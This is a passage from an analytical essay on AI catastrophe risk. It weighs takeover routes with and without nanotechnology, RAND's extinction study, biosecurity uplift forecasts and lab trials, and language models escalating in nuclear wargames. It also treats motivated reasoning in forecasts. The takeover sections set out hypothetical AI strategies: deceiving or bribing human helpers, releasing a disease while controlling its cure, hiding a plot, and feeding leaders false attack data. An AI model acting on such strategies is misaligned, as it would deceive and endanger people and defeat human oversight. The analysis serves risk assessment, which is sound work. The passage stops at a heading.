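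titotal and Kokotajlo disagreed less than it seemed about what is possible in principle. titotal was over 95% confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria could exist, if any materials could be used. They disagreed mainly about how long experiments would take. titotal pointed out that accurate simulations of molecules can take weeks on a supercomputer and are still approximations, so somebody has to order parts, prepare samples, and work out why the last experiment failed. Kokotajlo thought that an AI could have people do this work, or set up an automated laboratory within a year or two.

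A rough calculation shows what his argument requires. Suppose titotal is right that the job would take 60 years at the human pace. To finish in three years, the AI has to work 20 times as fast, so even if its thinking took no time, the steps it can't speed up must make up no more than 5% of the original time. If experiments that nobody can speed up make up a tenth of that time, the job takes at least six years. Thousands of laboratories working in parallel would help a great deal, but not with experiments that depend on the results of earlier ones.

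AI has already achieved the first step of Yudkowsky's older scenario. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins with high accuracy, and two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer. This is evidence that AI can solve hard problems in molecular science. But AlphaFold learned from many structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Moriarty's team could hardly see a diamond surface, so AI has no comparable data for learning to build with diamond. AI is therefore likely to transform engineered biology well before it produces Drexler's machines.

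titotal's view of AI as a research tool also dates from 2023, when it helped mostly with coding and bureaucratic applications. That is a poor guide to how much the thinking part of the work could speed up now. But Moriarty's team failed to get clear images of diamond largely because of slow work at the bench. A key difficulty was restoring the tip of the probe each time it lost its atomic structure, and preparing good diamond surfaces also took a lot of effort. Faster thinking would help less with work of that kind.

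Kokotajlo's scenario matters more for (c) than his 50%. He imagined a million superintelligences with "an obedient human nation of servants", and he didn't claim that they would work in secret. titotal replied that the systems might betray one another and that some of the servants would warn the world. Even if neither happened, an AI with a country at its command would already have a good deal of power. Nanotechnology might then let it wipe out humanity quickly, but it would not explain how the AI gained that power without a fight.

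### Winning without nanotechnology

Most people who expect an AI takeover don't think it requires nanotechnology. An AI could get human helpers by tricking or threatening people, or by hiring or bribing them with money it had earned or stolen. Some writers compare this to Stalin, who became dictator without any superhuman ability. But Stalin took years, relied on allies, and inherited a state that other people kept running. An AI that rose this way would need its subjects, so it would have a strong reason to keep most of them alive. Persuasion alone would therefore lead to a takeover with survivors, and an AI that wanted extinction would also need a way to kill everyone.

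Robots could eventually replace the helpers. One defender of the extinction argument imagines that everyone suddenly dies, leaving a single AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It has one chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots scavenge more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and every chip runs another copy of the AI. They repair one another and assemble new robots from spare parts. Solar panels can last 30 years, so the AI has plenty of time to learn to make its own.

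A critic had argued that power grids would fail within days and the AI would fail with them. After noticing that the AI in the thought experiment had its own solar power, the critic agreed that it could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully. An AI might therefore need much less than a fully automated world economy before it could do without people. However, the thought experiment begins with everyone already dead, and a few hundred survivors with hammers could destroy two robots and a solar panel.

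*Engineered biology* is the obvious way to kill people quickly, but Yudkowsky rejects a pandemic as a substitute for nanotechnology. In the discussion of titotal's second post, he wrote that a superintelligence needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the people who keep its computers running. He suggested that it could adapt algae, which already run on sunlight and copy themselves, to build new computers. Such algae would have most of the advantages of nanotechnology, but they are almost as speculative as diamond bacteria.

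Another commenter combined the substitutes in a scenario where an AI releases a disease, controls a scarce medicine that holds it off, and keeps a small group of people alive to maintain its machines until it can replace them. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book tells a related story, in which an engineered disease makes people more dependent on AI. Such plans don't need molecular assemblers, but they wouldn't defeat humanity all at once. For months or years, the AI would have to manage frightened survivors who knew that something had gone terribly wrong. If they rebelled successfully, the result would be the kind of partial catastrophe that is rare according to (c).

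| What the AI relies on | Speed | Who is alive just after the attack | What it means for (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying nanomachines | Unknown research time, then one blow | Probably nobody | Strong support |
| A disease, with no industry of its own | Weeks or months | Some people, while the AI loses power | Counts against (c) |
| Robots | Years of building, perhaps a quick attack | People the robots can't reach | Support, if the AI waits until it is ready |
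| Persuasion | Months or years | Most people | Support, but with little extinction |

A capable AI would see the problem with the second row and avoid it, but an AI with the uneven judgement of the Hugging Face agents might not. It could be good enough at biology to start a plague but too poor at planning to notice that its power supply depended on the people it killed.

A slow build-up also gives people longer to discover the plot, but discovery doesn't always lead to mass death. Suppose people have a 10% chance each year of discovering a plot, and one discovery in five leads to a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity and leaves the survivors free. A plot that takes one year then has a 2% chance of causing such a war and a 90% chance of success. If it takes five years, the chance of war rises to 8% and the chance of success falls to 59%.

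The longer build-up makes a partial catastrophe four times as likely, but a successful takeover is still about seven times as likely as a partial catastrophe. In the remaining third of cases, people stop the AI without a catastrophe. So (c) could be true even if nanotechnology is impossible, provided that the AI hides well or that people usually stop it before it causes a catastrophe. The figures give less support to a high extinction share, because an AI that takes over with robots or human helpers has to make a further effort to kill everyone. It might also spare them, for the reasons Greenblatt gives.

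### Does anyone have to name the weapon?

Defenders of the extinction argument often reply that Yudkowsky offered diamondoid bacteria as an example of what might be possible, and that a superintelligence would presumably think of something better. If so, showing that the example fails barely weakens the conclusion.

A commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* replied with a story in which Alice repeatedly says that a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an expert shows her that the boilers are fine, she says the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. She could still be right, but her listeners should believe her a little less. Another commenter objected that the original warning was about a saboteur on board, and that a boiler explosion was only one answer to people who kept asking what a saboteur could do.

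The first commenter's side then pointed out that if someone offered the ten clearest ways to sink the ship and all ten failed, everyone should worry less. One failure should therefore also reduce worry, but by a smaller amount that depends on how likely each example was to work.

Suppose you are 90% sure that a superintelligence could win quickly by some means. The table shows how sure you should be after one proposed method fails, and after ten fail independently. The calculations assume that none of the methods would work if a quick victory were impossible.

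| Chance that each method works, if a quick victory is possible | After one failure | After ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 86% | 20% |
| 2% | 90% | 88% |

The second row describes someone who never expected the particular examples to work. That person can consistently hold almost the same belief after the examples are refuted. But examples with only a 2% chance of working were also very weak evidence that a quick victory was possible. It is inconsistent to use diamondoid bacteria to show that the danger is real and then call them a mere illustration when a physicist finds a problem.

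The case for a quick victory would then have to rest on a general argument, such as the record of more capable groups defeating less capable ones with methods the losers never imagined. That record is real, and it makes Kokotajlo's comparison with the aeroplane fair. But people have also confidently predicted technologies that didn't arrive on time. titotal gives the example of fusion power, which enthusiasts described for more than three decades as 20 years away, even though they understood the physics. If the argument relies on an unnamed invention, we can't judge whether that invention will arrive, as the aeroplane did, or be delayed, as fusion power has been.

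It also can't show how many people would survive. The claim that a superintelligence would win doesn't depend on any particular weapon, because robots, disease and persuasion could each produce that result. But the claim that it would win suddenly and leave nobody alive depends on a weapon that could kill everyone quickly. Nanotechnology is the only one in the table that clearly fits that description, and it also has the weakest experimental support.

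## Nuclear and biological weapons: how likely, and how far could it go?

Nuclear weapons and laboratories that can build viruses already exist, so people could cause an enormous disaster with the help of AI systems much weaker than a takeover would require. This is why nuclear and biological weapons are the usual candidates for an AI catastrophe that stops short of extinction. How many people they could kill at most is a separate question from how much AI raises the chance that somebody uses them, and the evidence on the two is quite different.

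### Could they kill everyone?

In May 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon at RAND, an American institute known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove it by working out how an AI might kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of society that left survivors as extinction.

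The researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries together own more than 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, Vermeer expects some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and crops fail. He points out that the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The comparison with the meteor is only mildly reassuring, since a much smaller event could still starve most large animals, but people, unlike dinosaurs, can store food and build shelters.

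*Disease* came closer. If a pathogen infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them, more than 800,000 people would survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which means fewer than one person in 1.6 million. Vermeer thinks a combination of pathogens could probably kill almost everyone they infected. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they understood the danger, which the AI would have to infect or kill some other way. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, the researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

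The most surprising result concerned the climate. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles. But factories can make other gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes would leave nowhere on Earth fit for people. That is less than the mass of plastic people make each year, but producing it would take a vast industry that somebody would have to hide for years. The researchers called this scenario a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, though they could not say how AI would help bring it about.

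An AI would need four things to succeed by any of these methods:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missiles or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough;
- the ability to keep working without people to maintain it.

The researchers concluded that an AI without all four abilities would fail. The last ability matters because society would collapse before everyone died, and the AI would still have to reach the survivors. Vermeer describes extinction by these means as immensely challenging, but he thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four abilities, perhaps without intending to.

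One passage of the study is in tension with this conclusion. The researchers considered combined attacks, in which nuclear strikes on the remaining population centres would make up for a disease that wasn't lethal enough. They also warned that the next natural disaster could wipe out a small surviving population. In that case nobody would have to find and kill the last survivors, and the attacker wouldn't need to outlive its own attack. How much this adds to the risk depends on how well small groups recover.

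### Control first, killing later

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that RAND's researchers studied the wrong sequence of events. Conquerors seldom win by killing everybody. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI could likewise take control by showing its strength, then kill everyone by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory also saw no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods RAND had thought of.

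A commenter replied that losing control doesn't make nuclear weapons any better at wiping out humanity, and that the Observatory had changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied methods of killing. The commenter also asked for a concrete example of a method that would work. The answer was that a ruler doesn't need a special method. Past genocides needed little technology, and a ruler could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. Nobody would be able to stop it, even if it took centuries.

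The Observatory is right that control would remove the obstacles RAND identified. Isolated communities are safe from a plague only while nobody has the time and power to look for them. But the argument concerns an AI that has already taken control, and Greenblatt and Yudkowsky disagree about whether such an AI would want everyone dead. The Dutch example doesn't help settle that question, because Germany wanted Dutch workers and food, most of the population survived, and other countries freed them five years later.

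If all of humanity surrendered as readily as the Netherlands did, an AI could take over after about a million deaths, far below the forecasters' threshold for a catastrophe. The Observatory's argument therefore suggests that takeover would be easier, but not that partial catastrophes are more likely.

RAND's fourth requirement and the Observatory's reply both imply that the same weapon can have different outcomes depending on who is left afterwards. Terrorists who released a deadly virus would probably die or lose their power along with everyone else, and isolated survivors could begin to rebuild. An AI with its own robots and power supply could continue the attack. This is a reason to expect only a small share of catastrophes from human misuse of AI to end in extinction, even when the weapon is the same one a hostile AI would choose.

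### How much does AI raise the risk of an epidemic?

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 skilled general forecasters, about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

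| Assumption | Risk in one year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies keep their most capable models private and stop users from tricking the models into giving forbidden help, and the law requires synthetic DNA sellers to screen their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would cancel most of the added risk.

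Most participants expected the condition in the second row to be met after 2030, but it was met by April 2025. That month, the institute and SecureBio, a group that works on biological threats, gave the test to OpenAI's o3 model, which matched the best team of virologists. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore imply a risk of 1.5% a year. Yet when the institute later surveyed a different group of 77 experts and superforecasters about 2028, the median was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. So either people hadn't absorbed the news about o3, or they worried less about a high score on the test once a model had achieved it.

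They had some reason to discount the score, because a test on a screen doesn't show whether AI helps anyone in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest experiment on this so far. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to the internet and the best language models of mid-2025. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus. Nobody told them how to do the tasks, and the models' safety filters were off.

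Four people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it.

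Other measures slightly favoured AI. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Experts often attribute results like these to a lack of hands-on skill, which nobody can learn from text, but that may be only part of the explanation. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* cites a later study of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND, which found that the models frequently gave wrong advice. This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, which will probably make fewer mistakes even though they won't give beginners hands-on skill.

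The trial was also easier than a real attack in one respect, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But a determined attacker could spend years on the work instead of eight weeks of half-days, and might already be a trained biologist. Nobody seems to have run a comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists, who could probably do much more with the same help.

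Before the results came out, the institute asked its 77 experts and superforecasters to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 12% success rate without language models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. So experts, who had been too slow to expect high test scores from the models, expected useful help in the lab too soon. Once they knew the results, their median forecast of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

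They also said their median forecast would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That fivefold increase in laboratory success would only about double their estimate of the risk, which suggests that they see a shortage of skilled people as one obstacle among several. Attacks are also limited by how few people want to release a virus.

### From an epidemic to a catastrophe

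An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far too small to count as a catastrophe. To compare these forecasts with the ones for extinction, we have to guess how many such epidemics would grow into catastrophes.

At 0.3% a year, there is about a 20% chance of at least one human-caused epidemic of this size by 2100. The tournament's superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. For the two figures to be consistent, about one in 25 of these epidemics would have to kill a tenth of humanity. That proportion is much higher than we would expect from natural diseases, since even the 1918 influenza killed less than a tenth. But someone may design a pathogen to spread and kill.

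If AI raised the annual risk to 1.5% and the proportion stayed at one in 25, the chance of a biological catastrophe by 2100 would be about 4%. That is more than the 3% the tournament's AI experts gave to human extinction by AI. The comparison is fragile, because it mixes the answers of different groups and assumes that the risk stays the same for 74 years. AI might also mostly add small, clumsy attacks. Still, the comparison shows how (a), the claim that extinction is more likely than a non-existential catastrophe, could fail because of misuse alone, even for someone who takes extinction by AI quite seriously.

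Safeguards could also fail or improve. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts greeted with tempered praise, according to a Science report listed by Homeland Security Newswire. AI companies' safeguards are less dependable in the long term, because people can run a freely downloadable model on their own computers and remove its restrictions.

### What developers report about newer models

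The language models in the trial are now more than a year old. For newer ones, most of the public evidence comes from system cards, the reports that companies publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model with CB-1 abilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 abilities could replace the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one.

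In June 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* placed the company's strongest model, Mythos 5, above the first threshold and below the second. Anthropic called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it also placed a new model, Mythos 5.1, below the second threshold, "with some uncertainty".

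These verdicts affect how large a disaster could be as well as how likely it is. Known pathogens have limits that doctors understand, and some have vaccines or treatments. A disease that killed 10% of humanity would more likely be a new one, so the second threshold matters more to the risk of catastrophe. The evidence for that threshold is also the weakest. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, noted how much the company's judgement depends on labour-intensive tests with people. The newest automated test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of dated from May, and Anthropic's strongest model had advanced two generations since then.

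Scientists have shown that specialised AI models can design entirely new viruses (RAND, *Biosecurity in the AI Era*, 2026). Those viruses infect bacteria, not people, so the result shows that the method works in principle, but not that anyone could design a virus capable of causing a human pandemic.

Some evidence about who might use such help comes from *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), which describes five cases that Anthropic made public in September, in which scientists used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported biological weapons. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, as Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, notes about one of the cases. Digi24 also quotes Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and security at King's College London, who says that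 when such people use AI, it amplifies the expertise they already have rather than removing the need for it.

The same report describes an alleged plot in India, where police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots to learn about the poison ricin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them. Ricin doesn't spread from person to person, so even a successful plot would have been millions of times smaller than a catastrophe. Trained groups are more likely than amateurs to carry out a very large attack, though amateurs may well carry out more attacks overall.

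All known suspects in biological weapons cases so far are people. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project by itself, bought biological materials for one, or released a pathogen.

### AI in a nuclear crisis

Nuclear arsenals already exist, so the danger is that AI makes their use more likely. According to The Sociable, RAND's researchers considered three ways this could happen. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions. AI could deceive the people making those decisions with propaganda about an enemy's intentions or with false technical data, such as signals of an incoming attack. Or an AI could take control of the weapons by hacking.

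Researchers have studied the first of these by having language models play the part of governments. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an experiment in which five models faced a simulated 14-day crisis and chose from 27 options, from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to the use of nuclear weapons, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The researchers found no pattern that predicted when a model would escalate.

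Later tests found large differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models behaved most aggressively when they played the United States. Models have improved a great deal since, and *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that frontier models show sophisticated reasoning in simulated nuclear crises. Sophisticated reasoning doesn't guarantee restraint, since human strategists have also reasoned carefully about when to threaten to destroy cities.

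These games are weak evidence about real crises. A model's choice from a list of options may reflect how it handles lists. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research showing that language models are not robust at multiple choice and can be sensitive to trivial changes in a prompt's format. A player may also escalate because nobody dies in a game. Most importantly, no nuclear state has announced that it will let a language model decide on a launch. The more realistic worry is that an exhausted adviser will ask one for options, and the games don't measure how often a president would follow the advice.

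In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China. These are political statements that no inspector can check, and Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, was not a party to either.

Even if every nuclear state kept such a promise, it would do little about deception, because a president who receives convincing false evidence of an attack is still a human in control. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly guessed that the alarm was false. An officer today might find it harder to doubt a false alarm if an AI had backed it up with matching radar data and intercepted messages. As the Existential Risk Observatory points out,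 RAND's full report treats both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and calls them non-existential only because a nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face makes hacking by AI easier to imagine, but a company's servers are far easier to reach than a launch system.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much all this adds to the danger. It wouldn't have to be much. The tournament's superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. If AI raised that by a quarter, it would add one percentage point, more than twice the 0.38% they gave to extinction by AI. (AI could also reduce the risk, for example by spotting false alarms that tired officers miss.)

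People could reasonably classify a nuclear war started by an AI's false warning as either an AI catastrophe or a nuclear one, but most forecasters probably think of it as nuclear. Counting that one percentage point under AI would lower extinction's share of the superforecasters' AI catastrophe risk from 18% to about 12%. The view that AI would kill either everyone or no one may therefore come partly from people classifying its lesser catastrophes under other causes.

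### Misuse compared with takeover

People who find misuse less plausible than takeover usually begin with motive. Most terrorists want something that mass death wouldn't give them, such as territory, revenge on a particular enemy or an audience. The few who do want mass death have found it hard to achieve. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a huge scale, but its attempts at biological weapons killed nobody, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed just over a dozen people. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would have both a motive to remove people who stood in its way and the competence to do it.

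States have the competence that Aum lacked, but they also have cities and populations to lose. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports an analysis arguing that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that a state programme can mostly get around such barriers, so other countries have to deter it. Deterrence has worked against nuclear attack for eighty years. It works less well for disease, because a government has to know whom to punish. In a paper listed by Homeland Security Newswire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns that AI could design agents that escape existing methods of tracing an attack to its source. An AI with no cities or population to lose would be even harder to deter, which gives some support to those who worry more about takeover.

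People who find misuse *more* plausible can reply that it needs far less to go right for the attacker. RAND's four requirements make the difference easy to see:

| Requirement | People start a pandemic with AI's help | AI's false warning starts a nuclear war | AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aim of causing extinction | No | No | Yes |
| AI control of physical systems | No, people do the work | No, officers launch the missiles | Yes |
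| AI deception of people | No | Perhaps only by mistake | Yes |
| AI survival without people | No | No | Yes |

The possibility of accidents is another reason to think a lesser catastrophe is more likely than extinction. RAND's researchers concluded that nobody could cause extinction by accident in any of their scenarios, but people have accidentally started epidemics and nearly started a nuclear war. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed counted laboratory leaks as well as deliberate attacks. If AI makes biology faster and cheaper, more laboratories will handle dangerous organisms, and some will be careless. The motive argument doesn't rule out disasters that nobody wanted, and almost all of those would leave survivors.

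Which danger is more plausible also depends on the kind of AI. As long as AI systems can't keep running without people, misuse and accidents are the more likely ways for AI to kill a great many people, because humans can supply whatever the systems lack. An AI that met all four requirements would need no human accomplices, and the obstacles that defeated Aum Shinrikyo would hinder it much less. It is therefore reasonable to worry more about takeover if one expects such an AI soon, and more about misuse if one expects decades of weaker systems.

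## What motivated reasoning is and how it could be shown

People who know the same forecasts and the same facts about weapons still disagree about whether AI is more likely to kill everyone or only a great many people. Some attribute the disagreement to what the other side wants to believe. Critics say people who predict doom find extinction easier to face than slow, partial harm. People worried about AI reply that those who dismiss the danger have money or careers at stake. Either charge could be true, but each is a claim about psychology and needs its own evidence.

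### How a wish affects reasoning

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. A person may want to reach the right answer, whatever it is, or to reach a particular answer. In ordinary use, "motivated reasoning" refers only to reasoning of the second kind.

On Kunda's account, people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they find enough support for it. Their wish affects what they remember and which rules they apply. A student who wants to do well at university may recall more of her successes than her failures, then work out a theory of why her personality suits academic life, without noticing that she could have made a case for the opposite.

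Asking forecasters whether they have been honest with themselves is of little use, because a motivated forecaster would sincerely say yes. A careful, well-referenced argument doesn't prove that its author had no motive either. People's wishes can also influence their conclusions most when the evidence is thin, as it is for human extinction.

A desire to be accurate can reduce bias, within limits. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements showed less bias, but only if they learned this before they saw the evidence. Someone who enters a forecasting tournament after ten years of reading about AI has already seen most of the relevant evidence, so a prize for accuracy may come too late to reduce their bias.

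### Other routes to the same forecast

Suppose several people each say AI has a 40% chance of killing everyone. They could have arrived at that number in very different ways.

| Explanation | How the person reaches 40% |
|---|---|
| Good reasoning | The evidence supports 40%, and the person weighs it properly |
| Wishful thinking | The person wants humanity to end, so its end seems likelier |
| A gain from the belief | The person would hate extinction, but believing in it brings comfort, status or income |
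| Fear | The person dreads extinction, and vivid thoughts of it make it seem likely |
| Selection | The person first arrived at 40%, then chose to work on AI risk because of it |
| Plain error | The person multiplies wrongly or trusts a false report |

Wishful thinking, in the strict sense, is believing an event is more likely because you want it to happen. This is a poor explanation for predictions of extinction, since very few people want everyone to die. Critics usually mean that the *belief* is rewarding, even though the event would be terrible. That is still motivated reasoning, but most experiments on wishful thinking test whether people who want an event to happen think it more likely.

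Unlike wishful thinking, fear makes an unwanted event seem more likely. This effect may not involve a motive, because frightening images can come to mind whether or not a person wants to believe them. But some people do have a motive for expecting the worst, which is to avoid disappointment.

Selection can fill a field with worried people even if nobody reasons badly. Imagine that 1,000 people look into AI risk and 100 of them conclude that extinction is likely. If half of those 100 go on to work on the problem, but only 2% of the other 900 do, the field will have 68 members, and 50 of them will think extinction likely. A survey of the field would find 74% agreement on a view that only 10% of the original group held. The 50 could still be right, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks.

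Something similar may have happened with forecasts of when AI will match human abilities. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) breaks these forecasts down by group. Among researchers trying to build such an AI, 54% of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away and 8% put it more than 75 years away. Among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, the figures were 13% and 50%. Enthusiasm may have made the researchers optimistic, but people who expected a wait of more than 75 years also had little reason to join the field. The data are too sparse to separate the two explanations.

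Plain error is also hard to rule out. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that every experiment said to show motivated reasoning could be explained without a motive. For example, a person who usually succeeds may blame a failure on bad luck because their past success makes bad luck the more likely cause. Kunda wrote her review partly to answer these critics, by describing how a motive could affect the steps of someone's reasoning.

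### Does wanting something make it seem likelier?

Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) explains that such a pattern does little to show that voters' preferences shaped their predictions. What voters knew about a candidate could have shaped both, or they could have come to prefer the man they expected to win.

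Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only experiments in which the researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and the participants could not control that outcome. In a typical experiment, from 1951, children drew cards from packs after hearing how many picture cards each contained. Almost half of the children expected to draw a picture card from a pack with only 10% picture cards when it would win them a point, but none did when it would lose them a point.

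The children's results were so extreme that the reviewers left them out of their averages. In the other experiments, the effect depended heavily on the question.

| Question | Type of event | Samples | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | Games of chance | 12 | Odds of a "yes" 2.26 times as high |
| How likely is it? | Games of chance | 9 | 0.01 standard deviations |
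| How likely is it? | Contests and other less artificial events | 5 | 0.20 standard deviations |

Odds 2.26 times as high correspond roughly to a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of people saying yes. But the effect vanished when people had to give a probability in a game of chance. Someone who knows that half the cards are winners can hardly put the chance of drawing one at 70%, but if asked what the next card will be, they have to guess and may guess the one they want. Five experiments in *The desirability bias in predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) support this explanation, called biased guessing.

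Forecasts of extinction are probabilities, but nobody knows the underlying odds, so the last row is the closest comparison. An effect of 0.20 is small by the usual standards, and the experiments behind it had conflicting results. People who watched a darts match were clearly too hopeful about their own team. In a trivia contest, people were too hopeful about their teammate in easy categories and too pessimistic in hard ones, so there was no overall effect.

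Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people restrain their bias when they know somebody will check their prediction. If so, forecasts of extinction are unusually exposed to bias, because nobody would be left to check a correct one. However, rewards for accuracy made no significant difference in the card experiments. Massey et al. (2011) followed American football fans through a season and found that they were as over-optimistic about their favourite teams after four months of results as after four weeks.

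Most of these experiments offered people something pleasant, but *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) used threats, in five experiments with 1,714 participants. People said which of two types of pattern had appeared on a screen. One type could bring a mild electric shock or a loss of money, whatever they answered, and they were worse at recognising that type. The effect was stronger when the patterns were harder to tell apart. It disappeared when the researchers offered gains instead of losses, and people then leaned towards pessimism.

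Multiplying the reward for a right answer by up to 200 didn't reduce the bias in the first three experiments. Larger rewards did reduce it in the fourth, where people could look for longer, but only among those who made more effort and became more accurate. Incentives therefore seem to help when people can collect more evidence, which they often can't for questions about superintelligence.

If this carries over to AI, fear should make people less willing to see signs of danger. But the comparison is loose, because the participants could do nothing about a shock that might come within eight seconds, whereas people who work on AI risk believe they can help prevent a disaster and so have a reason to look for signs of one.

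Psychologists have also proposed that fear can raise estimates. On one theory, high stakes excite people, who then mistake their excitement for a sign that the event is likely. FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, records one attempt to replicate this work, in 2016, which failed.

Wishful thinking might follow from a reasonable rule. Melnikoff and Strohminger argued in 2024 that people treat a pleasant or unpleasant surprise as evidence and update their beliefs on it as they would on any other. Borghi and Shankar reanalysed three of the five experiments in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"* (2025), and the results held up, but the data for another were missing.

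The psychologist Tali Sharot finds that people are usually hopeful about their own lives and gloomy about their country's future. Motivated reasoning may not fully explain this, since people know their own circumstances well and learn about the rest of society largely from bad news. It is also unclear what the pattern predicts about beliefs on AI risk, because extinction is a public disaster that includes one's own death. If anything, it would favour belief in a lesser catastrophe, in which society collapses but people can imagine themselves surviving.

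A bias of the size found in the darts experiments would explain at most half of the disagreement about AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study. On one measure in the darts experiments, supporters of the two teams differed by 3 to 10 percentage points. In the follow-up study, the median worried participant and the median sceptic ended about 20 points apart on existential catastrophe. Years of commitment to a cause might well have a bigger effect than ten minutes on a darts team, but the experiments don't show how much bigger.

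### Why a motive doesn't refute an argument

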